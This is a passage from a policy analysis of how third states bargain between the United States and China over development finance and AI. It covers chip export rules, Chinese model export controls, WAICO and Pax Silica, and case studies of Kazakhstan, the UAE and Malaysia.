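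Borrowers closer to China accepted fewer conditions, and the difference was largest for politically sensitive ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in a country's distance from China was associated with 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an average of 2.1 among projects that had any such conditions. The link with Chinese projects was weaker, as each additional Chinese project was associated with about 1% fewer conditions overall and no significant change in those on the rule of law.

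The UN votes are hard to interpret, because a government that dislikes scrutiny may both vote with China and fight the World Bank's transparency rules without mentioning a Chinese loan. Siding with the United States may also bring softer terms. Clark and Dolan (2021) found in *Pleasing the Principal* that countries voting with the United States had to enact fewer reforms, in fewer and softer policy areas. According to McLean, they found no effect of Chinese aid on how demanding the conditions were. Her own estimates show an advantage for countries close to either power. Some of the benefits that seem to come from playing the two powers against each other could therefore be rewards for loyalty. A state cannot easily earn such rewards from both, because countries that vote like China tend not to vote like the United States.

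### Why most donors noticed little change

Officials who negotiate with African governments should have noticed if China had seriously weakened Western donors. Swedlund surveyed the heads of donor agencies' country offices and asked whether the possibility of Chinese money reduced their bargaining power. Of the 49 who answered, in 15 African countries, 20% said yes, 47% said no and 33% were not sure. She also asked them to rate from zero to ten how much they considered China when planning or negotiating aid, and the average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.7.

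More Chinese money made little difference to the answers. An increase worth 1% of a country's national income went with a rise of only one percentage point in the chance that a donor reported weaker bargaining power, and the true figure could plausibly be zero. Some officials may have been reluctant to admit weakness, even anonymously. Officials from multilateral agencies such as the World Bank gave China more weight than officials from national agencies did (5.0 against 2.3 for decisions on future aid). This fits Hernandez's finding better than the overall averages do. The two studies would also be easier to reconcile if the tables were read as a loss of one or two conditions in a hundred, since few negotiators would notice so small a change.

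Swedlund's fieldwork in Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda, which included more than 100 interviews with donor and government officials, suggests why China had so little effect. Chinese money went mostly into roads, dams, pipelines and mines, while Western donors spent most on health, education and other social services, which a finance minister could not fund with a loan for a dam. Western aid was also much larger.

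| 2000–2011, as a share of national income | Chinese official finance | Traditional aid | Traditional aid as a share of government spending, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5.32% | 9.00% | 26.1% |
| Tanzania | 0.44% | 11.43% | 43.6% |
| Uganda | 0.55% | 13.09% | 49.5% |

Even Ghana's figure for Chinese finance is too high, because it includes a $3 billion loan that turned out to be fully commercial. These governments were hedging by taking money from both sides, and they could not do without the Western money.

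Where both sides offered to build the same thing, China competed fiercely, mostly on speed. Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, wrote that a contract that took five years to agree with the World Bank took three months with the Chinese. A donor official in Tanzania recalled hearing that Western donors who wanted a road in 2012 would start in 2007, while the Chinese would start in 2011 and finish on time. China was faster partly because it did without environmental and social safeguards. A lender can thus win business by asking for less paperwork, without offering more money. The study of loan conditions would detect this advantage only if the World Bank responded to it.

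Swedlund also doubts that China caused the loss of influence that some donors did expect. Officials in all three countries worried more that oil, gas and foreign investment would let governments manage without aid. The same growing economies attracted Chinese companies, so their arrival could coincide with the donors' loss of influence without causing it.

Studies of how much donors gave, rather than what they demanded, also disagree. *China in Africa*, which combines statistical tests with interviews in three recipient countries, reports that total funding to a country from development banks and traditional government donors changed little whatever China did. But Kilama (2016), in *Evidences on Donors Competition in Africa*, found that Western donors responded to Chinese influence by giving more aid to countries with natural resources or strategic importance. Both findings can be true if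 only a few countries received the extra money. That would fit the auction model, in which a country with oil should do better than one whose choice matters to neither power.

The two groups of lenders might also stop competing. *Towards convergence and cooperation in the global development finance regime* (2015) argues that China and the Western donors were adopting each other's practices, which limited African governments' chances of playing one off against the other as they had during the Cold War. That trend may not have lasted, because relations between Washington and Beijing have since worsened, but nothing in these studies suggests that the lenders will always compete.

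### Tied contracts and the cost of changing supplier

Infrastructure loans also determine who does the building. In 2011 Uganda's parliament approved a $350 million Chinese loan for a toll road from the capital to the main airport, on condition that the government use Chinese contractors. A state-owned Chinese company that the World Bank had blacklisted for fraud got the work. Ghana's $3 billion oil infrastructure loan, signed the same year with the China Development Bank, reserved 60% of the contracts for Chinese companies. This exclusivity was partial, since Ghana could still hire others for the remaining 40% and borrow elsewhere.

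The Ghanaian loan also shows how the bargaining changes after a loan is signed. Ghana was to repay it by selling 13,000 barrels of oil a day to a Chinese state company. When oil prices fell, the bank reportedly asked for another 2,000 barrels a day. Ghana complained that the loan had become too expensive and that it had been misled, and cancelled the half it had not yet used. It could do this fairly easily because much of the infrastructure had not yet been built. But in 2015, having failed to raise enough on international markets, it had to go back to the IMF, borrowing $918 million for an economic reform programme.

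Leaving is harder with a telecoms network, which needs spare parts, software and upgrades for years after installation. A power that fears spying or sabotage may also offer a government cheap finance for a mobile network on the condition that it excludes the rival's equipment. The government would give up a supplier but still get its network, whereas AI restraint would mean giving up a capability.

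Suppose power B's equipment is 4 cheaper than the alternative, and power A would pay up to 10 to exclude it. Before anyone has built the network, A can secure exclusion by offering the state a subsidised loan worth 4. If B cuts its price by another 3, the loan has to be worth 7. The state gains from the rivalry either way, since it gets a cheaper network from B or a subsidy from A.

Now suppose that B has already built the network and that replacing the equipment would cost 9. With B's price advantage of 4, excluding B now costs the state 13, which is more than A will pay. The state refuses A's offer because it is locked in, not because its bargaining position is strong, and B can exploit that by charging more for upgrades. Without any offer from A, B could raise its charges by up to 13 before the state would do better to switch. If A's offer of 10 remains open, B can raise them by only 3.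 An offer that the state never accepts can therefore still save it money, if B believes the state might accept it.

Excluding B costs A least before the government signs its first contract, but A may not yet know how much it will mind B's presence. B has an incentive to sell the first network at a loss and recover the money later. The government can protect itself by fixing the price of maintenance and upgrades in the original contract, or by splitting the network between two suppliers from the start. A split network costs more to run but keeps the threat to switch believable.

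A government with an installed network can also offer partial exclusion, such as building a separate network for its own communications without B's equipment. If 6 of the 10 that A would pay is for protecting government secrets, and the separate network costs the state an extra 2, A and the state can agree on any payment between 2 and 6. Removing B from the public network as well would be worth only another 4 to A and would cost the state far more. B therefore keeps most of its business, and A gets the part it cares about most. As with Bernheim and Whinston's object in two parts, the state earns less this way but does not have to break with either power.

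Such a compromise works only if a government can protect itself without restricting everyone else. A ministry that runs its calls over separate equipment is safer whatever equipment the public uses. But a government that kept large AI training runs out of its own data centres while allowing them in private ones would remove little of the risk that a limit on training powerful AI is meant to prevent.

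## What the United States and China now offer on AI, and on what conditions

A country that wants to use AI needs chips, a data centre, a cloud service and a model. It may also need a loan, trained staff and some say in international rules. The United States and China both offer something towards each of these. American companies own most of the world's compute, while Chinese companies give away models that are close to the best. Both governments began to tighten their terms in late 2026.

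### American technology as a package

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that made exports of American AI a goal of foreign policy. An executive order that month created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Packages that the Commerce Department selects can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The order did not promise any country a set amount of chips or money, and sellers still need any export licences that American law requires.

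A package spares a small government the work of assembling a system from several suppliers. But a buyer that takes every layer from one group of companies may find it expensive to replace any one layer later, as with a telecoms network.

The plan got a mixed reception. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told ministers from several Asian countries that "American AI is open for business". According to Scott, even officials in allied countries were wary of promoting American dominance, and the insistence on American products revived the interest of countries such as South Africa and Indonesia in working with China. However, Scott gives no example of a government that switched supplier.

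Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is the diplomatic side of the American offer. Its members say they will cooperate on AI supply chains, but the commitments are non-binding, so membership gives them no right to buy American chips. Singapore signed the founding declaration, and eleven months later the United States imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips sent there.

Third states get most of what they receive through ordinary commerce. A local company can buy chips, at about $30,000 for an H100 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, or the country can host an American-owned data centre. Hosting brings in investment without the government paying for the chips. American companies have their own reasons to build abroad. The Standard (2026) notes that developers build near users to reduce delays in time-sensitive tasks such as payment processing, and some countries require companies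 to store data locally. But the host owns neither the chips nor the models, and Washington can restrict both by order.

### Chinese models, training places and WAICO

Open-weight models, which are free to download, are the part of China's offer that is clearly available now. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses can adapt models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen to their own tasks, keep their data in-house and control their running costs. They do not necessarily get the training data, or unlimited rights to modify and redistribute the models.

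Chinese developers release free copies of their models partly to win customers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness brought them trust and worldwide adoption but cost them revenue. A third state can therefore get these models without promising Beijing anything, but it has no contract entitling it to the next one.

Epoch estimates Huawei's chip output this year at less than 4% of Nvidia's. A buyer would also have to compete with China's own developers for those chips.

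President Xi Jinping added several pledges in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Over five years, China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. It would also set up AI application centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and promote its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training is modest in scale, because even if only the 38 countries that have signed up to WAICO shared the places, each would get about 26 a year, and the pledge covers developing countries in general. The reported pledges include no sum for data centres or quantity of chips.

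WAICO offers membership of a formal organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The 29 original signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. The number later rose to 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk.ru. It gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but Russia's decree adopting the agreement took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

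Signatories get a say in any common standards WAICO develops, but how much influence this gives them depends on whether non-members follow those standards. Without the United States, WAICO cannot set rules for the companies that own most of the world's compute. Pax Silica, by contrast, includes important suppliers, but its members have made no binding promises to each other.

### The American attempt to ration chips

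The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is a test of whether third states get better terms from Washington when they might buy from China instead. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days in office, and it divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan and Finland, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, faced a cap on how many they could buy.

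American export law measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The ordinary cap was 790 million TPP for each country through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, or some $1.5 billion at the 2025 price. Companies that met security conditions could apply for more. A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American ones. In effect, Washington was offering chips in return for a limited form of restraint, and it set the terms when there was no competing offer.

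Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell to the countries in the middle group, objected strongly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the rule would lead those countries to turn to China for AI infrastructure and services. If he was right, the cap would not have kept the technology scarce, and the United States would have lost customers.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the later chip controls, says the decision came amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. The Commerce Department's main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier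 status. The department also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law, which suggests its officials took Huawei seriously as a competitor abroad.

Fear of Chinese competition probably explains part of the withdrawal, but other motives would have led to the same decision. Chip makers wanted the sales whoever their competitors were. Governments such as Poland's could resent their rank even if they didn't intend to buy from Huawei. The new administration also preferred separate deals to a single worldwide formula and had little attachment to its predecessor's policy.

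China also lacked the chips to make the threat fully credible. A country that wanted far more than 50,000 H100s could hardly have bought the rest from Huawei. The objection is stronger as a prediction about the longer term. Early foreign orders could help Huawei improve its chips and persuade more programmers to write software for them, so American companies had reason to worry even if capped countries did not switch at once.

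Washington's later actions also suggest that this fear was not decisive. Eighteen months after dropping the caps, it imposed licence requirements on five countries from the former middle group, although buyers there could still threaten to turn to China. The third states had got the caps removed, but had no commitment that they would stay removed.

### New American licences and a threatened tax

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule that took effect three days later. Its stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to rent the best American chips, which they could not legally import (BIS 2026). The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on exports of model weights.

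Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS can add other countries later. The rule sets no national cap, so a state cannot know in advance how many chips it will be able to buy. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, but the list also includes Singapore, so the licence requirement does not look like a penalty for joining.

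Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company can install in Malaysia without one. This partly answers the old objection to the diffusion rule, since American cloud companies can still serve the market before Chinese ones do. The exemption also makes it easier for these five countries to host American-owned compute than to own compute themselves.

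The second requirement applies to data centres everywhere. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer between sites. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 750 H100s would reach the training limit in their draft agreement in about 16 days, but would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. No released Chinese model is thought to have used that much training compute. The threshold therefore obstructs frontier training much more than smaller projects.

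This is close to an exclusivity condition. A data centre that wants American chips must give up its largest Chinese customers or ask Washington for permission to keep them. If it will not give its suppliers information about its customers, the rule presumes that the suppliers know of a forbidden use. There is an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the US government's new name for AI in general.)

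The Commerce Department also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and might respond by imposing import restrictions or putting offenders on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such disclosure is a small part of what Scher and colleagues would require of a third state. It did not exempt Malaysia from the licence requirement, so Washington did not reward it with easier access to chips.

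The limits on renting are open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by 22 November. A court could therefore overturn the limits, though an operator planning a data centre would be unwise to rely on that.

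On 20 November President Trump went further, telling reporters that American companies building data centres in other countries would pay "a tremendous tax", because otherwise China would "take all of them". Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that he named a planned data centre in Finland, a NATO ally and one of the 18 countries that the diffusion rule had left almost unrestricted. Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his own officials, and he gave no legal text, tax rate, timetable or legal authority. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that the power to tax belongs to Congress. A separate Senate draft, described in Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), would tax receipts from data-centre services in general.

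If Trump carried out the threat, he would undermine the rest of the American offer. The November rule makes American companies the easiest source of advanced compute for the five countries, and the exports programme is supposed to help such companies sell abroad, but a tax on building there would discourage them. Even if nothing comes of it, the threat makes an American promise less valuable, because a host government has to consider that a later order could stop the project. Morgan and Xia's model allows for such broken promises.

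### Chinese limits on exporting models

By the summer, Beijing was also considering restrictions. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported, via Reuters, that officials had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the commerce ministry led the talks, which covered both closed and open-weight models. This was shortly after the American order that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, a suspension Washington partly lifted after about two weeks.

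On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or licenses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an exporter would need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a frontier model if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

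The first test would have little effect for now. ChinaTalk, drawing on Epoch's data, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed two trillion parameters. More will follow, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ranking test is the least predictable because different rankings put different models on top, and the draft would count several kinds, including one based on how often people use a model.

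The proposal would leave much of the Chinese offer intact. It exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's downloadable weights would stay available. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet from the developer's servers. Even a new open-weight release could qualify for automatic approval. The commerce ministry says that in most such cases companies could export as soon as they had filed the paperwork (Xie and Huang 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua).

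Installing a restricted Chinese model on computers abroad would count as an export. Automatic approval could cover installation on the developer's own overseas cloud, but a foreign government that wanted the model on its own machines might have to wait for a licence. The American rule has a similar effect on chips, so both powers are making it easier for a third state to use their technology through American or Chinese companies than to own or control it.

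The ministry also promises members of WAICO "more convenience and support" for the technology exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. If Beijing follows through, members will get a material benefit that non-members don't. But the promise sets no minimum, and a member could not use it to demand a particular model.

The new limits were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. But since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, and some companies have changed what they release. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without downloadable weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial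 reasons, since it earns more from customers who use its servers than from people who download a free copy. According to ChinaTalk, however, developers also have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

Cyberattack capabilities are where the two powers come closest to withholding the same thing. China proposes to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models. In the United States, Anthropic has offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. Even without an agreement between the governments, these limits mean that a third state can demand less in return for going without such capabilities. But older open-weight models weaken this effect. Researchers at the security company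 CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

### Where China can replace the United States

A threat to turn to China is worth most at the layers where China could actually take over.

| Layer | Could China replace the United States? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | For a few buyers, not for most | Huawei's low output and demand inside China |
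| Data centres | Buildings and power supply, yes | Filling them with chips |
| Cloud services | Partly | Dependence on the same scarce chips |
| Models | For most ordinary uses | Licences for future models, slower development |
| Finance | Largely | A loan does not provide a licence to buy chips |
| Training | Yes | Small number of places so far |
| A voice in rules | In a different organisation | No authority over American companies |

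Models are the strongest part of China's AI offer. A state with its own chips can keep running a model it has downloaded even if Beijing restricts later ones. The copy will fall behind the newest models, but a hospital or tax office may not need those. China therefore weakens any American demand backed by a threat to withhold a model, at least for capabilities already available in an open-weight release.

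China cannot make the same offer on chips, and the American rule may make doing so harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough training capacity. If these companies lose their rented chips, they will probably want more of Huawei's, which would leave fewer for export. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on training systems. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether these systems can sustain long training runs.

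The chip shortage could also weaken China's offer of models. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. This is one source's estimate of an extreme case, and Moonshot may have an interest in exaggerating the damage. Still, the United States can influence the quality of China's free models by controlling the chips used to train them, and China has no comparable hold over American models in this trade.

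Data centres and cloud services fall in between. Chinese companies can finance and build a data centre abroad. The October draft would require licences for some technology for large computing clusters, but it would automatically approve centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad. If they use American chips, however, the November rule applies, and if they use Huawei's, they compete with developers in China for them. Many Nvidia chips are already in third countries, so a government could run Chinese models on those for years. It would then have two suppliers, but they wouldn't compete with each other, because it would still need the United States for more chips and China for newer open models.

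Finance and training are easier to replace, so they give neither the United States nor China much leverage. A state can borrow from another lender or send its engineers to a university in a third country, but neither a loan nor training can make up for a refused chip licence.

These limits apply to third states as a group. Huawei cannot replace Nvidia in dozens of countries, but shipping a few thousand chips to one of them would use only a small part of its output. A state that China especially wanted to win over could therefore credibly threaten to switch away from the United States even for chips, though a less important neighbour could not. A shipment of that size could also be enough to break the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

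## States that deal with both, and Washington's demand that they choose

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica, the American AI initiative, and WAICO, the Chinese one. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, counted 25 signatories of Pax Silica on 22 October 2026 and found no others in WAICO. Some other governments buy from both powers without joining both groups, and others have given up one power's equipment to get the other's. In August 2026 Reuters reported that American officials had drafted a letter telling partner countries to choose.

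### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's main asset in this bargaining is its minerals. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum. A gallium plant and a US-backed tungsten mine are still only planned. The country can also offer data-centre developers land and cheap coal power.

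Kazakhstan lacks chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that the US company Meta published. Kazakhstan has things that both powers want, but it depends on the United States for chips that China can hardly replace.

The American offer to Kazakhstan had two parts. On 15 June 2026, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan signs $10 bln in AI deals with Firebird, NVIDIA* (2026), Kazakhstan signed agreements with Firebird, a US data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. The agreements concern Data Center Valley, a site beside the coal power stations of Ekibastuz in the north-east. On 25 June the country's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington.

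The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists investment, technology transfer and access to partner markets among the expected benefits, but describes them as opportunities and gives no amounts. Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026) reports that at the signing Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, announced a training programme with Stanford University for all members.

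Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference that opened the next day, and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement covers civilian cooperation, common standards and narrowing technological gaps but, according to The Times of Central Asia, does not mention access to computing, procurement or data sharing. WAICO itself thus gave Kazakhstan prestige and a say in future rules.

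China also offers Kazakhstan investment and technical cooperation outside WAICO. Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Kazakh figures cited in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, an Associated Press report. That money went to the whole economy and arrived before Kazakhstan joined either grouping, so it was not a payment for joining WAICO. The two countries are also developing AI models for managing water, and Kazakh space engineers have trained in China to use satellite data for disaster warnings.

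### What the data-centre deal is worth

News reports describe the Firebird deal as worth $10 billion, up to $10 billion or more than $10 billion. The official release, Government of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*, calls it a "planned $10 billion investment", so Stan (2026), in *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*, is right to treat $10 billion as a possible total. The release's headline names Nvidia as a signatory, but the two documents it lists are Firebird's cooperation agreement with the AI ministry and its binding term sheet with Kazakhtelecom, the state-run telecoms company.

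The planned size of the project has also varied.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | Money | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Government release | $10 billion planned | 300 megawatts (MW) of power available, room for 1,000 |
| 19 July | Prime minister's report to the president | Over $10 billion in foreign investment | 250 MW, of which 125 in the first phase |
| October | AI minister | $10 billion planned | 186 MW in 2027 |
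| 30 November | The Astana Times | No total given | 304 MW in three data centres in 2027 |

Some of these figures may cover different sets of buildings. The number of chips is also unclear. The government release gives 100,000 as the planned total for the full $10 billion, while Trend's *Kazakhstan secures $10B for AI Data Center Valley backed by NVIDIA* gives about the same number for a first phase costing $5 billion. A first phase of 125 MW would provide 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. One of the planned Nvidia GB300s can draw more than that by itself, so 100,000 chips fit the full 250 MW better.

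Kazakhtelecom is due to pay $1 billion of the first $5 billion, so Kazakhstan is funding part of this data centre itself. The government expects at least $3 billion a year in export revenue. To reach that, the data centre would have to earn about $3.40 an hour from each of its 100,000 chips, around the clock, before electricity costs.

By late November the site was under construction, but power had become the main worry. In *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*, Kemelova (2026) reports that the country used 124.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and generated 123.1 billion. Running 304 MW continuously would take another 2.7 billion a year. The national grid operator expects a surplus by 2029 even with the data centres, but this depends on a large programme of new power stations. Not all the contracts were final either. On 2 October Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's local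 company had signed what RUSI calls an initial agreement to build a data centre.

### What Kazakhstan gave, and whether rivalry paid for it

Kazakhstan formally gave up very little. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, though it calls for members to screen investments and protect sensitive technology. Kazakhstan was already selling uranium to American reactor operators, and American officials were discussing minerals with Central Asian governments before Kazakhstan joined.

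US licensing rules on American chips may restrict Kazakhstan more than the declaration does. The November threshold allows about 750 H100s to be rented to a Chinese company without a licence, which is well under 1% of the capacity planned at Ekibastuz. Chinese AI developers are short of computing power and would be natural customers for a data centre in a neighbouring country, but Kazakhstan cannot sell them much without Washington's permission, so it may have to turn away large Chinese customers even if it keeps its seat in WAICO.

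China's competing offer probably did not cause the Firebird deal. Firebird signed a month before WAICO was founded, and its partners gave commercial reasons. An Nvidia vice president at the signing spoke mainly about Kazakhstan's energy. But this timing does not rule out Chinese influence. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan* reports that Tokayev backed China's proposal for an AI organisation while in Beijing after a regional summit in Tianjin. That was before Pax Silica existed, so American officials could have seen Kazakhstan leaning towards China and hurried to sign it up. No document has appeared to show that they did. By contrast, Hoover's 1955 paper shows that fear of Soviet help moved Washington to offer money for Egypt's dam, though it withdrew the offer seven months later.

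Kazakhstan would also probably have joined both groupings without any bidding. Its governments have long pursued what they call a multi-vector policy of keeping useful relations with competing powers. Kukeyeva's *From Balancing to Active Hedging* describes how this policy became more active after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and examines six directions of hedging, including towards Russia, Europe, Turkic countries and the Gulf states. A government that hedges this widely may accept a second partner even if doing so brings no better offer from the first.

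### The United Arab Emirates gives up Chinese equipment

The United Arab Emirates had energy, a great deal of state money to invest, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to China. G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that advanced chips sold to G42 could end up helping China. Unlike Kazakhstan, the UAE therefore had an existing relationship with China that Washington wanted it to end.

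G42 had to choose between the Chinese hardware it already had and American chips, which were better but needed Washington's approval. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a binding security agreement that the two companies had drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

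The larger gain came in May 2025, when the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the UAE promised in return to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. The Commerce Department did not authorise chips for G42 until November 2025, when it approved up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

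The UAE got this access by giving up its Chinese supplier and investing in the United States. Its Chinese ties helped because they gave it something to give up. Similarly, American aid to Egypt had risen most after Egypt broke with Moscow. But a state can make this kind of concession only once. After G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, carrying out a threat to return to Huawei would have meant paying to install it again.

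It is also unclear whether the break earned the UAE more than it would have received anyway. On the same day in November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the same number of chips for Humain, a new Saudi company that had no Huawei network to remove. American companies wanted the Gulf's money and electricity whatever G42 did about China. The break was probably a condition of the sale but did not determine its size.

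Washington's conditions were mainly about hardware. The UAE belongs to Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO. Humain, in neighbouring Saudi Arabia, buys Nvidia chips but also launched a platform in September 2026 that runs on a Chinese company's open model, according to Business Standard. A Japanese professor quoted in the same report expects Japan, a close US ally, to use cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk tasks.

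### Malaysia and 3,000 Huawei chips

Malaysia has land and power close to Singapore, a large chip packaging and testing industry, and an important position on the route chips take to China. Washington wants it to police that route, so Malaysia can offer enforcement as well as a place to build. American cloud companies were already investing there when a Chinese alternative appeared.

In May 2025, days after the US Commerce Department issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that a Malaysian AI project would use 3,000 of them by 2026. The government backed away almost at once, and its trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed. As an opening bid, 3,000 chips was small but believable, because Huawei could easily supply that many.

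The announcement cannot explain Malaysia's biggest gain that month, relief from the caps in the AI diffusion rule, because Washington had already said it would drop them for every country in the middle group. After the government disowned the Huawei project, Malaysia moved closer to the American position. In July it began to require permits for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to align more closely with American export controls. The general American tariff on Malaysian goods remained 19%, the same as for Thailand and Indonesia at the time, though the agreement exempted some products.

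Thirteen months later Washington included Malaysia in its new licence requirement for advanced chips. By then Malaysia had disowned a Chinese supplier and tightened its own controls, but it got no lasting right to buy the chips.

Without these measures, the restrictions might have been harsher or come sooner. Even if so, Malaysia was making concessions to avoid a loss, and China did nothing visible to compensate it. The UAE received chips and investment for its concessions partly because it could invest in the United States on a scale Malaysia could not match.

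### Indonesia and Brazil stay outside Pax Silica

Indonesia and Brazil were founding signatories of WAICO, and neither has joined Pax Silica. Indonesia has nickel and copper for the electronics industry and a very large market. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, told reporters that the country should be able to belong to both groupings and "choose the best system". Her remark describes hedging, since she did not ask either power for better terms, and Indonesia has not announced any that it obtained by comparing offers.

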